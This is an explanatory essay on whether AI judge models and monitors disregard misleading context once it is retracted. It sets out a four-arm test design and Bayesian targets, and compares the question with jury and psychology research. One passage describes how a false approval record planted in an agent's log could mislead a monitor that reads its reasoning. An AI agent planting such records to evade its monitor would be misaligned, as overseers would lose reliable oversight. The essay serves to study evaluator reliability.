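# Can an AI evaluator disregard misleading context after it has been corrected?

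## What it means for an evaluator to be corrected

An AI evaluator is a model that judges something else, such as by scoring an essay, choosing between two answers, or raising an alarm about what another program is doing. Sometimes part of the text it works from is false or should not influence its verdict. Whoever notices the mistake will often add a correction and let the evaluator continue. The question is whether the evaluator then gives the same verdict it would have given if it had never seen the bad text.

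Most evaluators are language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. A judge model is a language model that scores, ranks or labels answers, texts or code. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge as a function. It takes a single item, a pair or a list, along with the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Developers use judges to measure how well a system performs, to provide feedback for improving a model during training, and to produce or label data. When verdicts are used in training, a wrong one can affect the next model without anyone having looked at it.

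A monitor watches another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. That system is often an agent, a model that runs commands, edits files and uses other tools on its own. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But reading the reasoning also exposes the monitor to more text that could mislead it. An agent's log might contain a false record that the security team approved a deletion, and a later message from the team denying that it did.

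Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into a model when it produces an output. This includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside documents and the conversation history. A correction to an evaluator is usually added to its context, and the text it corrects stays there unless someone removes it.

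### A plagiarism note, withdrawn

Suppose a school uses a judge model to score essays from 0 to 5. The plagiarism office attaches a note to one essay saying that the student copied it from a website, but the office has mixed up two students. It discovers the error before the judge scores the essay. The note is misleading context, meaning text that pushes a verdict away from what the evidence supports.

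A retraction is a later statement that earlier information was false or unfounded. The office can retract the note by adding that it was a mistake and has no basis, but the judge has to take this on trust. A refutation also gives the evidence or the true account. Here it might include the matching report with the other student's name on it, and a new search that finds no match for this essay.

A teacher might instead tell the judge to score the essay without regard to the note. This instruction to disregard leaves open whether the note was true. It differs from a retraction, and the difference matters because not all improper information is false. The note might have described a real offence in another course, which the school's rules bar graders from considering. A teacher couldn't honestly retract that but could still tell the judge to ignore it. The extra text might also be merely irrelevant,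 like a randomly drawn score.

The last remedy is removal, which means deleting the note and having the judge score the essay from scratch. The judge then has nothing to disregard, whereas with the other three remedies it has both the note and the correction in its context and must give the note no weight. Keeping information from an evaluator in this way is called blinding.

### Four arms

To tell whether a correction worked, we need to know what score the judge would have given without the note, which is the clean baseline. The baseline need not be the right score, because we use it to measure the note's effect and not the judge's accuracy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judge models score student essays in Portuguese and English, and on the Portuguese essays the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. But a harsh judge is harsh with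 or without a plagiarism note, so its harshness largely cancels out when we compare the judge with itself.

The full test scores the same essay under four conditions, or arms. The numbers here are invented.

| Arm | What the judge has in its context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | the essay | 4.2 |
| Clean plus correction | the essay and the withdrawal | 4.2 |
| Misled | the essay and the note | 3.6 |
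| Misled and corrected | the essay, the note and the withdrawal | 4.0 |

Three quantities follow:

contamination effect = misled − clean = 3.6 − 4.2 = −0.6

residue = misled and corrected − clean = 4.0 − 4.2 = −0.2

residual fraction = residue ÷ contamination effect = −0.2 ÷ −0.6 = 1/3

The note lowered the essay's score by 0.6 points and the withdrawal raised it by 0.4, so a third of the note's effect remains. A residual fraction of 0 means that the verdict has returned to the clean baseline, and a fraction of 1 means that the correction had no effect. A negative fraction means that the judge has overcorrected and given the essay a better score than it would have received if nobody had accused the student. The fraction doesn't establish whether a sensible evaluator should always return to exactly 4.2, since a withdrawn accusation may still carry some information.

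None of the three formulas uses the clean-plus-correction arm, and many experiments omit it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard design in psychology, which has three conditions. Participants read a report, for example about a warehouse fire, that either gives a false cause and corrects it, gives the false cause without correcting it, or never mentions it. These conditions are enough if the correction only undoes the false claim, but a correction is also text and can shift a verdict on its own.

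Suppose the withdrawal also reminds the judge to be fair to the student, and the reminder makes the judge more generous. The clean essay with the withdrawal attached now scores 4.4. The score of 4.0 in the last arm then falls 0.4 short of what the judge gives when it has the same withdrawal and no note, so two thirds of the note's effect is still there, and the generosity had hidden half of it. Or suppose that the mere word "plagiarism" makes the judge suspicious, and the clean essay with the withdrawal scores 4.0. The note has then left nothing behind, and the whole loss of 0.2 comes from the wording of the correction. The quantity that separates these cases is an adjusted residue:

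adjusted residue = misled and corrected − clean plus correction

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had judge models score fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a few lines of metadata that gave an earlier, low score. That score was irrelevant because the researchers had drawn it at random, but the judge had no information showing this. In one part of the study, GPT-4.1 scored a single summary 100 times without the metadata and 100 times with each of four earlier scores. Its average was 4.245 without the metadata and 3.817 with it. When the researchers added an instruction to disregard earlier scores, the average with the metadata rose to 4.043, but the average without it also rose, to 4.500. The instruction therefore did not reduce the anchor's effect on this summary, since the gap was now 0.457, slightly more than the original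 0.429. If the researchers had not also tested the instruction without the metadata, comparing 4.043 with 4.245 would have suggested that it removed just over half of the effect. One model and one text prove little about instructions in general, and the same warning did better on a separate labelling task.

Experiments on people can go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) showed participants obscure false claims, fact-checks of those claims, both or neither, then scored how far their reasoning agreed with the claims on a scale of 0 to 10. When the test came straight after the reading, people who had seen neither scored 5.01, people who had seen only the claims 5.22, people who had seen only the fact-checks 3.65, and people who had seen both 3.49. Comparing the people who saw both with those who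 saw only the fact-checks gives an adjusted residue of −0.16. Comparing them instead with the clean group, who saw neither, gives a residue of −1.52, which wrongly suggests a huge overcorrection. Nearly all of that drop came from learning that the claims were false, which the clean group had no way of knowing.

The residual fraction is useful only if the misleading text had a clear effect in the first place. In the same data, the bare claims had moved people by only 0.21 points, a difference that chance could explain, so dividing −1.52 by 0.21 gives a useless fraction of about −7.

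Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, also ran all four arms on people, using invented news reports in which the false information was the cause of an event. Among participants tested without delay, a denial alone lowered reliance on the false cause by 0.48 standard deviations. Participants still relied on the false cause 0.37 standard deviations more after reports with both the false cause and the denial than after reports with only the denial. Comparing the reports that had both with reports that had neither would have understated how much the false cause still influenced participants after the denial.

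In the clean-plus-correction arm, the judge reads a withdrawal of a note it never received. This seems strange, and a reader might infer that there was something to hide. Prike and colleagues had pilot readers rate how odd each report seemed with only the denial in it, and chose the least odd for their first experiment. For the essay, the correction might say that the office has checked the essay and found no plagiarism, which makes sense with or without an earlier accusation.

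The clean arm also needs care, because if the note adds a paragraph to the context, part of its effect may come from the added text regardless of what it says. Prike and colleagues put a neutral sentence in place of the false cause. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide refund and insurance requests after looking up similar past cases. As a control, they included a lookup that returned no cases, so the model went through the same exchange but got no information from it.

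### Why the average is not enough

Suppose two essays each carry a false plagiarism note that the office has since withdrawn. The first has a clean baseline of 4.2, and the judge gives it 4.5 after the correction. The second has a clean baseline of 3.1 and gets 2.8. The residues are +0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the correction worked perfectly, although neither student got the score the judge would have given without the note. If the pass mark is 3.0, the second student fails because of the note.

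The fix is to drop the signs before averaging. The average residue here is 0, but the average absolute gap is 0.3. A school can use the average residue to see whether withdrawn accusations push its grades up or down overall, and a student can use the average absolute gap to see how far a single grade is likely to be off. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports that telling models to ignore a person's race and gender reduced some of the average differences between groups, but moved individual responses further from those the models gave without that information.

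The absolute gap has a weakness of its own: it is never zero, even when nothing is wrong. A judge model that scores the same essay twice, with the same context, may give two different scores. Part of this comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance goes into each choice of word. Turning it down to zero reduces the variation and often fails to abolish it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judge models rescored the same sample of Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus agreed with itself at 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 0.877. Older and smaller judges can do a good deal worse. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to *The Coin Flip Judge?*

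's titular coin flip, the variation between repeated runs on the same item.

A steady average can conceal this variation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical comparison at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, yet 21.2% of the outcomes changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. If someone had inserted and withdrawn a false note between those runs, a reader could easily have blamed the note for all 105 changes.

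The natural baseline for the gap between corrected and clean verdicts is the gap between one clean run and another. Suppose the judge's scores for an essay scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scatter follows a bell curve, two clean runs will differ by 2/√π times that, or about 0.23 points, on average. An experiment that ran each arm once and found an average absolute gap of 0.23 would have found nothing beyond chance variation. Averaging 25 runs in each arm shrinks the expected gap from chance to about 0.05, so a remaining gap of 0.3 would stand out clearly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) similarly recommends rerunning the judge a few times and reporting the spread when ranking AI models. However, Sunkavalli found with the essays that averaging makes a judge's score more stable without making it more accurate.

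For verdicts such as pass or fail, Yorke offers a formula that carries over directly:

excess disagreement = disagreement between the two setups − average of each setup's disagreement with itself

Here the two setups would be the clean arm and the corrected arm. Both need repeat runs, because a change in the context can affect a judge's consistency as well as its verdicts. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the original setup. Repeat runs differed from each other on 21.2% of prompts in the original setup and 5.6% in the new one. The difference between setups exceeded the average of these two rates, 13.4%, by 28.2 percentage points.

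A harmless correction can look destructive unless its effect is compared with how much decisions change when the ordinary procedure is repeated. Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard against wrongly recorded past decisions, in which a model decided each past case again before the evaluator received it. Even when all the records were right, the evaluator's decisions differed from its ordinary ones in 21.6% to 30.4% of cases, depending on the version of the safeguard. But repeating the ordinary procedure changed 14.7% of decisions, and the researchers could distinguish the excess over that rate from zero for only one of the four versions.

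Because the evaluator is a model, the school can give it the essay without the note, then with it, then without it again. As long as each run starts from a fresh context, no run affects the next. A teacher cannot unread the accusation, and one who scored the essay beforehand will remember the score. Experiments on people therefore compare groups, or the same people's answers to different stories. They yield averages, which can show that an accusation lowers grades but not that it lowered a particular grade. Christian and Mazor make the same point about bias in general. They note that one can measure the bias in a model's single decision by holding everything else constant, which is impossible with a person.

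The clean baseline score has to come from the same model version as the corrected score, and companies replace their models often. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average severity shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. One of the judges became unavailable halfway through the study. All four arms should therefore run on the same version at about the same time.

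## How far a verdict should move when information is withdrawn

Whether a corrected verdict ought to return to the clean baseline depends on what was wrong with the information.

The withdrawn information may have been false, like the plagiarism office's note, which carries no information about this essay. After the withdrawal, the judge model should rate copying as no more likely than it did before the note, and the score should recover.

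Withdrawn information may also be true but barred by a rule, like a student's real offence in another course. The judge can go on believing that the offence happened, but it must give the score it would have given without knowing about it. An experimenter who asked the judge whether the student had ever cheated, and counted a yes as residue, would be measuring the wrong thing. Inadmissible evidence in trials is often like this. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) point out in *Retractions* that the information jurors must disregard is often meaningful, so it is not clearly irrational for them to remain influenced by it, even if that breaks the court's rule.

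Finally, some information was never relevant to the question, like the randomly drawn earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues showed their judge models. The verdict should then match the clean baseline both before and after correction. People often fail at this. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a story about thefts in a small town and asked them, after each clue, how likely it was that one of two suspects was guilty. Some clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, and participants knew the probabilities. They still changed their answers after 76.3% of these uninformative clues, often resetting to exactly 0.5 even when earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. These resets almost vanished when the uninformative clue was replaced by a plain message that there was no new information. So irrelevant text can distort a verdict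 without favouring either side, by leading the judge to disregard real evidence. Across many essays, a similar reset would pull high scores down and low scores up, and these changes could cancel out in the average residue.

### The arithmetic of a retraction

For false information, the target follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

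new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 0.50, or even odds, that the student copied the essay. Suppose also that the office attaches notes to copied essays three times as often as to honest ones. The note then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 and raises the probability to 0.75. If the judge then learns that the office had the wrong student, the ratio becomes 1, because the office would have attached the note to this essay whether or not its author had copied. The probability returns to 0.50.

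That treats the withdrawal as certainly right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the withdrawal is itself the mistake, in which case the note is as good as it ever was. The judge should then weigh the two possibilities:

0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.525

The residue of 0.025 is a tenth of the note's original effect of 0.25, which matches the one-in-ten chance that the withdrawal is wrong. On these assumptions, the two fractions are equal whatever the starting probability, so comparing them gives a rough check on a measured residue. In the four-arm example, a third of the note's effect remained after the withdrawal. If the score falls in proportion to the suspicion, that is reasonable only if the withdrawal has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A small penalty is consistent with the arithmetic, but a school might refuse to allow even a tenth of the original effect because it considers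 it unfair for a withdrawn accusation to count against a student at all.

A retraction can also change how much the evaluator should trust the source, which can move the target either way. Suppose the office had attached two independent notes to the essay, each with a ratio of 3. Together they raise the odds to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. If the office withdraws one, deleting that note leaves 3:1, or 0.75. But an office that mixed up students in one note may have done so in the other. If the remaining note now deserves a ratio of only 2, the target is 0.67. If the office instead rechecked both notes and withdrew only one, the remaining note is more credible, and a ratio of 4 would justify 0.80. An experimenter who took 0.75 as the target would see overcorrection in the first case and residue in the second, although the evaluator reasoned correctly in both.

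Some psychologists think this explains part of the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information they know has been retracted. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that the effect can result from a rational process. Many of their participants held assumptions that would justify some remaining influence, but very few could carry out the full calculation. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* adds that it matters whether the sources of the original information and the retraction depend on each other. For example, an office that is careless with its notes may also be careless when it withdraws them.

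### Retracting a ball from an urn

An experimenter can therefore call a residue an error only if the retraction has just one correct reading. Gonçalves and colleagues designed such a retraction using coloured balls. A box holds four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue, and one "truth ball", which is yellow or blue with equal probability. Participants see balls drawn one at a time, with replacement, and estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. They see each ball's colour but not whether it is the truth ball. Three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two are if it is blue. A yellow draw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3/2 and should raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.60.

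After two or more draws, the computer sometimes picks an earlier draw at random and reveals whether it was noise. Because it picks from all the draws, not just the noise draws, learning that one was noise gives no information about the others. This avoids the complication that arose with the office that rechecks both notes.

A participant who has seen a yellow ball and then a blue one should put the probability at 0.50. If the blue ball turns out to be noise, only the yellow one counts, and the answer should be 0.60. Someone who has seen a single yellow ball should also answer 0.60, as should someone who has seen yellow, blue and yellow again. The researchers compared the retraction with both of these cases. The comparison with the single yellow ball gives the residue. The comparison with the extra yellow ball shows whether people have trouble with retractions in particular, since anyone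 who is merely slow to change their mind should be equally slow after a retraction and after an extra ball.

People did not fully disregard retracted information. In the main version, with 366 participants, answers after a retraction remained on average 3.2 percentage points away from those without the retracted ball. Retractions also moved answers 3.7 points less than equally informative new balls, which moved them 7.4 points on average, so a retraction had about half the effect of a new ball. *Learning versus Unlearning* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported a shortfall of about a third.

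Forgetting can't explain the shortfall, because all the draws stayed on the screen. It doesn't seem to come from people defending an earlier answer either, because it was similar when participants answered only once, at the end of the round. Telling one group that a noise ball carried no information and that "you should ignore that you have seen it" made no significant difference.

Distrust of the labels is a more serious possibility. If a participant thought there was a 10% chance that a yellow ball labelled as noise was really the truth ball, the right answer after that one retracted draw would be 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and half of the draw's effect would remain. This doubt matters more here than in the essay example because, if the label were wrong, the draw would be conclusive. But the shortfall was no smaller among participants who seem to have trusted the labels, in that they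 reported knowing the truth ball's colour when the computer revealed the ball.

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that retractions are harder to process than new evidence. A ball's colour is direct evidence about the truth ball. Learning that a draw was noise is informative only when combined with the colour of that draw, which takes an extra step of reasoning. People took nearly 10% longer over a retraction than over an equivalent new ball, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw, since they could go back to their previous answer. The shortfall against a new ball was then 35% to 40%, compared with 50% to 55% overall. This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a task can be slow and error-prone for other reasons.

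It is an open question whether language models have the same difficulty. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models revise probabilities as evidence accumulated, for example to classify invented proteins from a series of measurements, and compared their answers with the exact ones. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models could compute the exact answers, and when they could run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists. These tasks involved new evidence rather than retractions. Still, if retractions are difficult because they require an extra step of reasoning, a judge model that must score immediately should have more trouble with them than one that can reason first.

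### An accusation that people let go of

*The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, 2025) describes a more lifelike experiment in which the correction worked better. In it, 200 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, learned about a fictional politician running for re-election. One prosecutor accused him of taking a bribe, and another later stated that there had been no bribe. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by about 7 to 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. After the denial, belief was within 3 points of its starting level, a difference that chance could explain. This held whether the politician belonged to the participant's party, the other party or no named party.

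The prosecutor's denial is itself evidence about the bribe, whereas the label on a noise ball only cancels an earlier piece of evidence. If the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the denial a ratio of 1/3, they offset each other, and belief returns to its starting point even if the participant still gives the accusation its full weight. This fits the urn results, where people responded more to a new ball than to an equivalent retraction. For the essay, it suggests that a new search showing no match could change the verdict more than a withdrawal alone.

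The two studies also differ in how firmly they can rule out a residue. Sanna and colleagues had about 65 people in each group and an initial effect of only about 8 points, so they could easily have missed a residue half that size. Their participants had also answered the same question before the accusation, so some may have gone back to their first answer, as people could in the urn task when the computer retracted the latest draw.

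Sanna and colleagues also calculated a separate target for each participant, whereas the urn has one correct probability. They asked each person how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to report a bribe, if there had been one and if there had not, and calculated from the answers what that person ought to believe. After the denial, participants' beliefs did not differ significantly from these targets. People can meet this standard even if their views of prosecutors are wrong, because it tests only whether their beliefs are consistent with each other.

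The experiment does not show how a retraction changes trust in the person who made the original claim. Participants trusted the accuser 10 to 18 points less than prosecutors in general, but they gave that rating before the denial, so the accusation itself had lowered their trust in him. The later rating, which was back at the starting level, was for the second prosecutor.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found the opposite with similar material. Their participants read mock social media posts that accused fictional candidates of misconduct, followed by posts that refuted the accusations. Participants still rated these candidates lower than candidates whom nobody had accused. The gap was about half a standard deviation right after reading and about a quarter two days later. It remained when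 the researchers counted only cases in which participants correctly recognised which posts they had seen. No group read a refutation without an accusation, so part of the gap may come from the refutation's mention of a scandal.

These participants rated how they felt about a candidate, whereas those in the bribery study estimated whether something had happened. A person can accept that an accusation was false and still like the accused a little less. An essay score is closer to a rating than to an estimate of fact, so a judge model that correctly reports that the student did not copy may still mark the essay down.

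The form of the false information matters too. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts thought well of an invented company. Respondents saw one analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a paragraph of reasons. In the cases that matter here, they then learned that it was about a different company. As in the plagiarism office's mix-up, the estimate should then return exactly to 50. The bare recommendation still shifted estimates by 1.3 points, and the version with reasons by 4.2. When the researchers replaced the reasons with neutral description, the difference between the two versions was no longer significant.

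Vividness therefore can't explain the difference between the urn and the bribery story, since it should have made the story linger and not the coloured ball. But it does matter for the essay whether the office sends a one-line flag or a paragraph about how the student cheated. Warning the reader in advance may not be enough. In a further experiment, respondents knew that the analyst's reasons concerned another company before they saw them, and their estimates still moved by 3.5 points.

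## Jurors and judges told to disregard evidence

Jurors, like the teacher with the plagiarism note, often have to disregard something they have already learned. For example, a witness may mention that the defendant has been to prison. If the defence lawyer objects and the judge agrees that the jury should not have heard it, the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. A limiting instruction lets jurors use evidence for one purpose but not another. They may, for example, treat an old conviction as a reason to doubt the defendant's testimony, but not as a sign that he committed this crime too.

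Much of what jurors have to ignore is true. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) divides the rules that exclude relevant evidence into two groups. Some keep out evidence that is likely to confuse jurors or carry too much weight with them. Others keep out good evidence to protect something else, such as a client's freedom to speak openly to a lawyer. This second kind of evidence is like the student's real offence in another course. Once jurors have heard it, the only remedy short of a new trial is an instruction to ignore it.

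American courts presume that jurors obey these instructions, though few lawyers believe it. Justice Robert Jackson called the idea "unmitigated fiction" in 1949, and Judge Learned Hand thought the instructions demanded a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. Sklansky (2013) explains in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* that the Supreme Court has defended the presumption more as a practical compromise than as a fact. The Court has also made exceptions. It does not trust jurors to ignore a confession that the judge later rules involuntary, or to count a defendant's confession only against him when it also incriminates a codefendant in the same trial.

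### The arms of a mock trial

Psychologists use mock trials to test whether jurors obey an instruction to disregard evidence, because in a real trial nobody knows what the same jury would have decided without it. Participants, often students, read or watch an invented case and give a verdict. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) describes the usual design, in which one group hears the disputed evidence, an objection to it and an instruction to disregard it. Researchers compare this group with jurors who never hear the evidence, and sometimes also with jurors who are allowed to use it because the judge overruled the objection.

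These groups match three of the four arms used for the essay. Jurors who never hear the evidence correspond to the clean arm, those allowed to use it to the misled arm, and those told to disregard it to the misled and corrected arm. "Misled" is an awkward word here, because the evidence may be accurate.

Many experiments have no comparison group of jurors who hear the evidence and are allowed to use it. Sklansky compares this to testing a drug on people with a disease and then comparing them with people who never had it, which can show whether the drug is a complete cure but not whether it helps. These experiments measure the influence that remains after the instruction, but not how much the evidence influences jurors who may use it, so they can't show whether the instruction removed most of the influence or none. Even fewer experiments include a group given the correction without the evidence.

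### One wiretap and two reasons to ignore it

In 1997, Kassin and Sommers ran the three-arm design with a fourth group added. Wistrich and colleagues report the results. College students read a summary of a trial in which a man was accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The evidence against him was weak, but for three of the four groups the summary also included a recorded telephone call in which he made incriminating statements to a friend. Those three groups differed only in how the judge ruled on the call.

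| What the jurors learned | Convicted | Difference from clean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the call | 24% | – |
| The call, which the judge admitted over an objection | 79% | +55 points |
| The call, which they must disregard because the police had no warrant | 55% | +31 points |
| The call, which they must disregard because the recording was inaudible | 24% | 0 |

When the judge cited the missing warrant as the reason to disregard the call, the residual fraction of the call's effect was 31/55, or 0.56, but none of the effect remained when the judge cited the sound quality.

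Many jurors in the warrant group were more likely unwilling than unable to put such damning statements out of their minds, since inability should have affected both groups. The recording was illegal, but it still captured a man incriminating himself, and some jurors may have been reluctant to acquit a probable murderer over a police mistake. The judge's instruction had some effect, as the conviction rate fell by 24 points, but these jurors seem to have given the evidence part of the weight they thought it deserved.

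The inaudible recording differs from the illegal one because, if nobody can make out what the defendant said, there is no reason to think he said anything incriminating. The judge's instruction to disregard it therefore worked as a retraction, which in Bayes' rule means that it reduced the likelihood ratio to 1. A juror who wanted only to find the truth had as much reason to return to the baseline as one who wanted to obey the judge, whereas with the illegal recording these two aims conflicted.

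The matching 24% figures don't prove that the correction worked for every juror, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A verdict is also a coarse measure, since a juror who is still slightly suspicious can vote to acquit.

Such a trace did appear in an experiment that used ratings instead of verdicts. Wistrich and colleagues describe how Golding and Hauselt (1994) recruited students for a supposed test of creativity and had an accomplice tell some of them unpleasant things about a teaching assistant. The students then rated how nice the teaching assistant was, from 1 to 10. Those who had heard nothing bad gave her an average of 9.33, and those who heard only the gossip gave her 6.58. The accomplice asked a third group to disregard the story because she probably shouldn't have told them. Their average was 6.71, so 95% of the effect remained. She told a fourth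 group that she had been thinking of someone else. Their average was 8.09, so 45% of the effect remained.

The accomplice made the same mistake as the plagiarism office, and the teaching assistant lost more than a point out of ten. As with the wiretap, people were much better at disregarding information when the reason given discredited it than when the reason only made using it improper. Their trust in the speaker may also matter, because an accomplice who confuses two people or regrets gossiping lacks a judge's authority.

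### What the other experiments add up to

Kassin and Sommers tested one case on one set of students. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, carried out a meta-analysis of 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, whether prosecution or defence, and instructions to disregard it did not return verdicts to where they stood without the evidence. In a passage that Sklansky quotes, they describe the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

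The judge's reason for excluding evidence mattered here too. Excluded evidence that favoured the prosecution kept more of its influence on jurors when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained it illegally. It kept less when the judge explained that it was unreliable, irrelevant or hearsay (a report of what somebody said outside court). Steblay and colleagues conclude that jurors resist giving up evidence they believe helps to prove something.

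A single average across all these cases is hard to interpret. In the wiretap experiment, the mean of the two residues is 15.5 points, which describes neither group. A small average residue might mean that instructions nearly always leave a little influence, or that they work completely for unreliable evidence and badly for reliable evidence. The way results vary with the reason for excluding the evidence suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

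Readers of the meta-analysis also disagree about whether instructions help at all. Sklansky concludes from it that instructions reduce the influence of the evidence without eliminating it. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007), in *Criminological Highlights*, a digest of research on crime, say there was some evidence of the opposite, with jurors giving the evidence more weight after the judge had drawn attention to it. Both agree that the evidence still has some influence after the instruction. Steblay and colleagues also calculated how many unpublished studies with null results it would take to overturn their findings, and the numbers were large enough to make a fluke unlikely. But as Sklansky points out, this calculation doesn't measure how much selective publication has exaggerated the effects.

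Giving jurors a reason to disregard evidence does not always help. Pickel (1995), whose results both Sklansky and Wistrich and colleagues discuss, found that mock jurors ignored hearsay whether or not the judge gave a legal explanation, but ignored a defendant's earlier conviction only when the judge gave none. Perhaps the explanation gave them time to dwell on the conviction, or convinced them that the rule was bad. Explaining why a rule exists is different from giving jurors grounds to think that the evidence is worthless.

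The content of the evidence also matters. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors successfully ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but when it was unusual, they leaned further towards conviction than jurors who had not heard it. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that people are better at disregarding information when it is not emotionally charged, when they don't need it to reach a sound decision, and when they are not busy with other demanding tasks. They consider the most important factor to be whether something has discredited the information or at least cast doubt on it.

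### Judges who made the ruling themselves

If jurors fail to disregard inadmissible evidence because they don't understand or accept the rules that exclude it, judges should do better. They know why the rules exist and have practice applying them. Judges also have to disregard evidence more often, because in a trial without a jury the same person decides whether evidence is admissible and then gives the verdict.

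Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 sitting judges at five conferences. The judges read short cases and ruled on them. Some versions of each case included inadmissible information and others left it out. Five kinds of information influenced their decisions:

- the amount a plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks
- a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
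- a plaintiff's criminal record
- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

In the settlement case, a teacher had lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, and the judges had to decide how much to award for pain and suffering. Before the trial, they had presided over failed settlement talks, in which some of them learned the plaintiff's demand. The materials included a reminder that settlement talks are inadmissible. Judges who had heard a demand of $175,000 awarded an average of $612,000, compared with $1,396,000 among judges who had heard no figure. In a second comparison, a demand of $10 million raised the average from $808,000 to $2,210,000.

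These averages make the effect look larger than it was for a typical judge, because a few very large awards can dominate them. The low demand reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1,000,000. The two groups that heard no figure judged almost the same case, yet their averages were $1,396,000 and $808,000, which gives some idea of how widely awards vary. Even so, both demands shifted the lower, middle and upper parts of the distribution in the expected direction. The demands carried some information, unlike the random earlier scores that influenced the judge models' scores in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues. A plaintiff's demand is some evidence of how badly he believes he has been harmed, but the rule forbids the judge to use it.

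In the privilege case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. The studio's owner was in a coma and could not contradict him. Some judges also had to decide for themselves whether the studio could obtain a recording in which the consultant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of the 45 judges who did not know about the recording, 25 (55.6%) found for the consultant, compared with 7 of the 24 (29.2%) who ruled that it was privileged and so could not count.

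Another 12 judges ruled that the studio could have the recording, and 3 of them (25%) found for the consultant. Judges who excluded the recording therefore found for the consultant at almost the same rate as judges who allowed it. If we treated the 12 as the uncorrected arm, the residual fraction would be about 0.86. This estimate is rough because the groups are small and the judges' own rulings determined their group. Only a comparison that includes all 36 judges who knew of the recording preserves the random assignment. Ten of those 36 (27.8%) found for the consultant, half the rate among judges who had not heard of the recording.

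Several judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case, and one added a box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

The judges did resist two kinds of information. When deciding whether the police had probable cause (good enough grounds) for a search, they were not swayed by what the search had turned up. They also resisted a confession that the police had obtained after a suspect asked for a lawyer. According to *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the research, 20.7% of the judges who knew of the suppressed confession convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who did not. This difference was not statistically significant, but only 105 judges received the case, so a true difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

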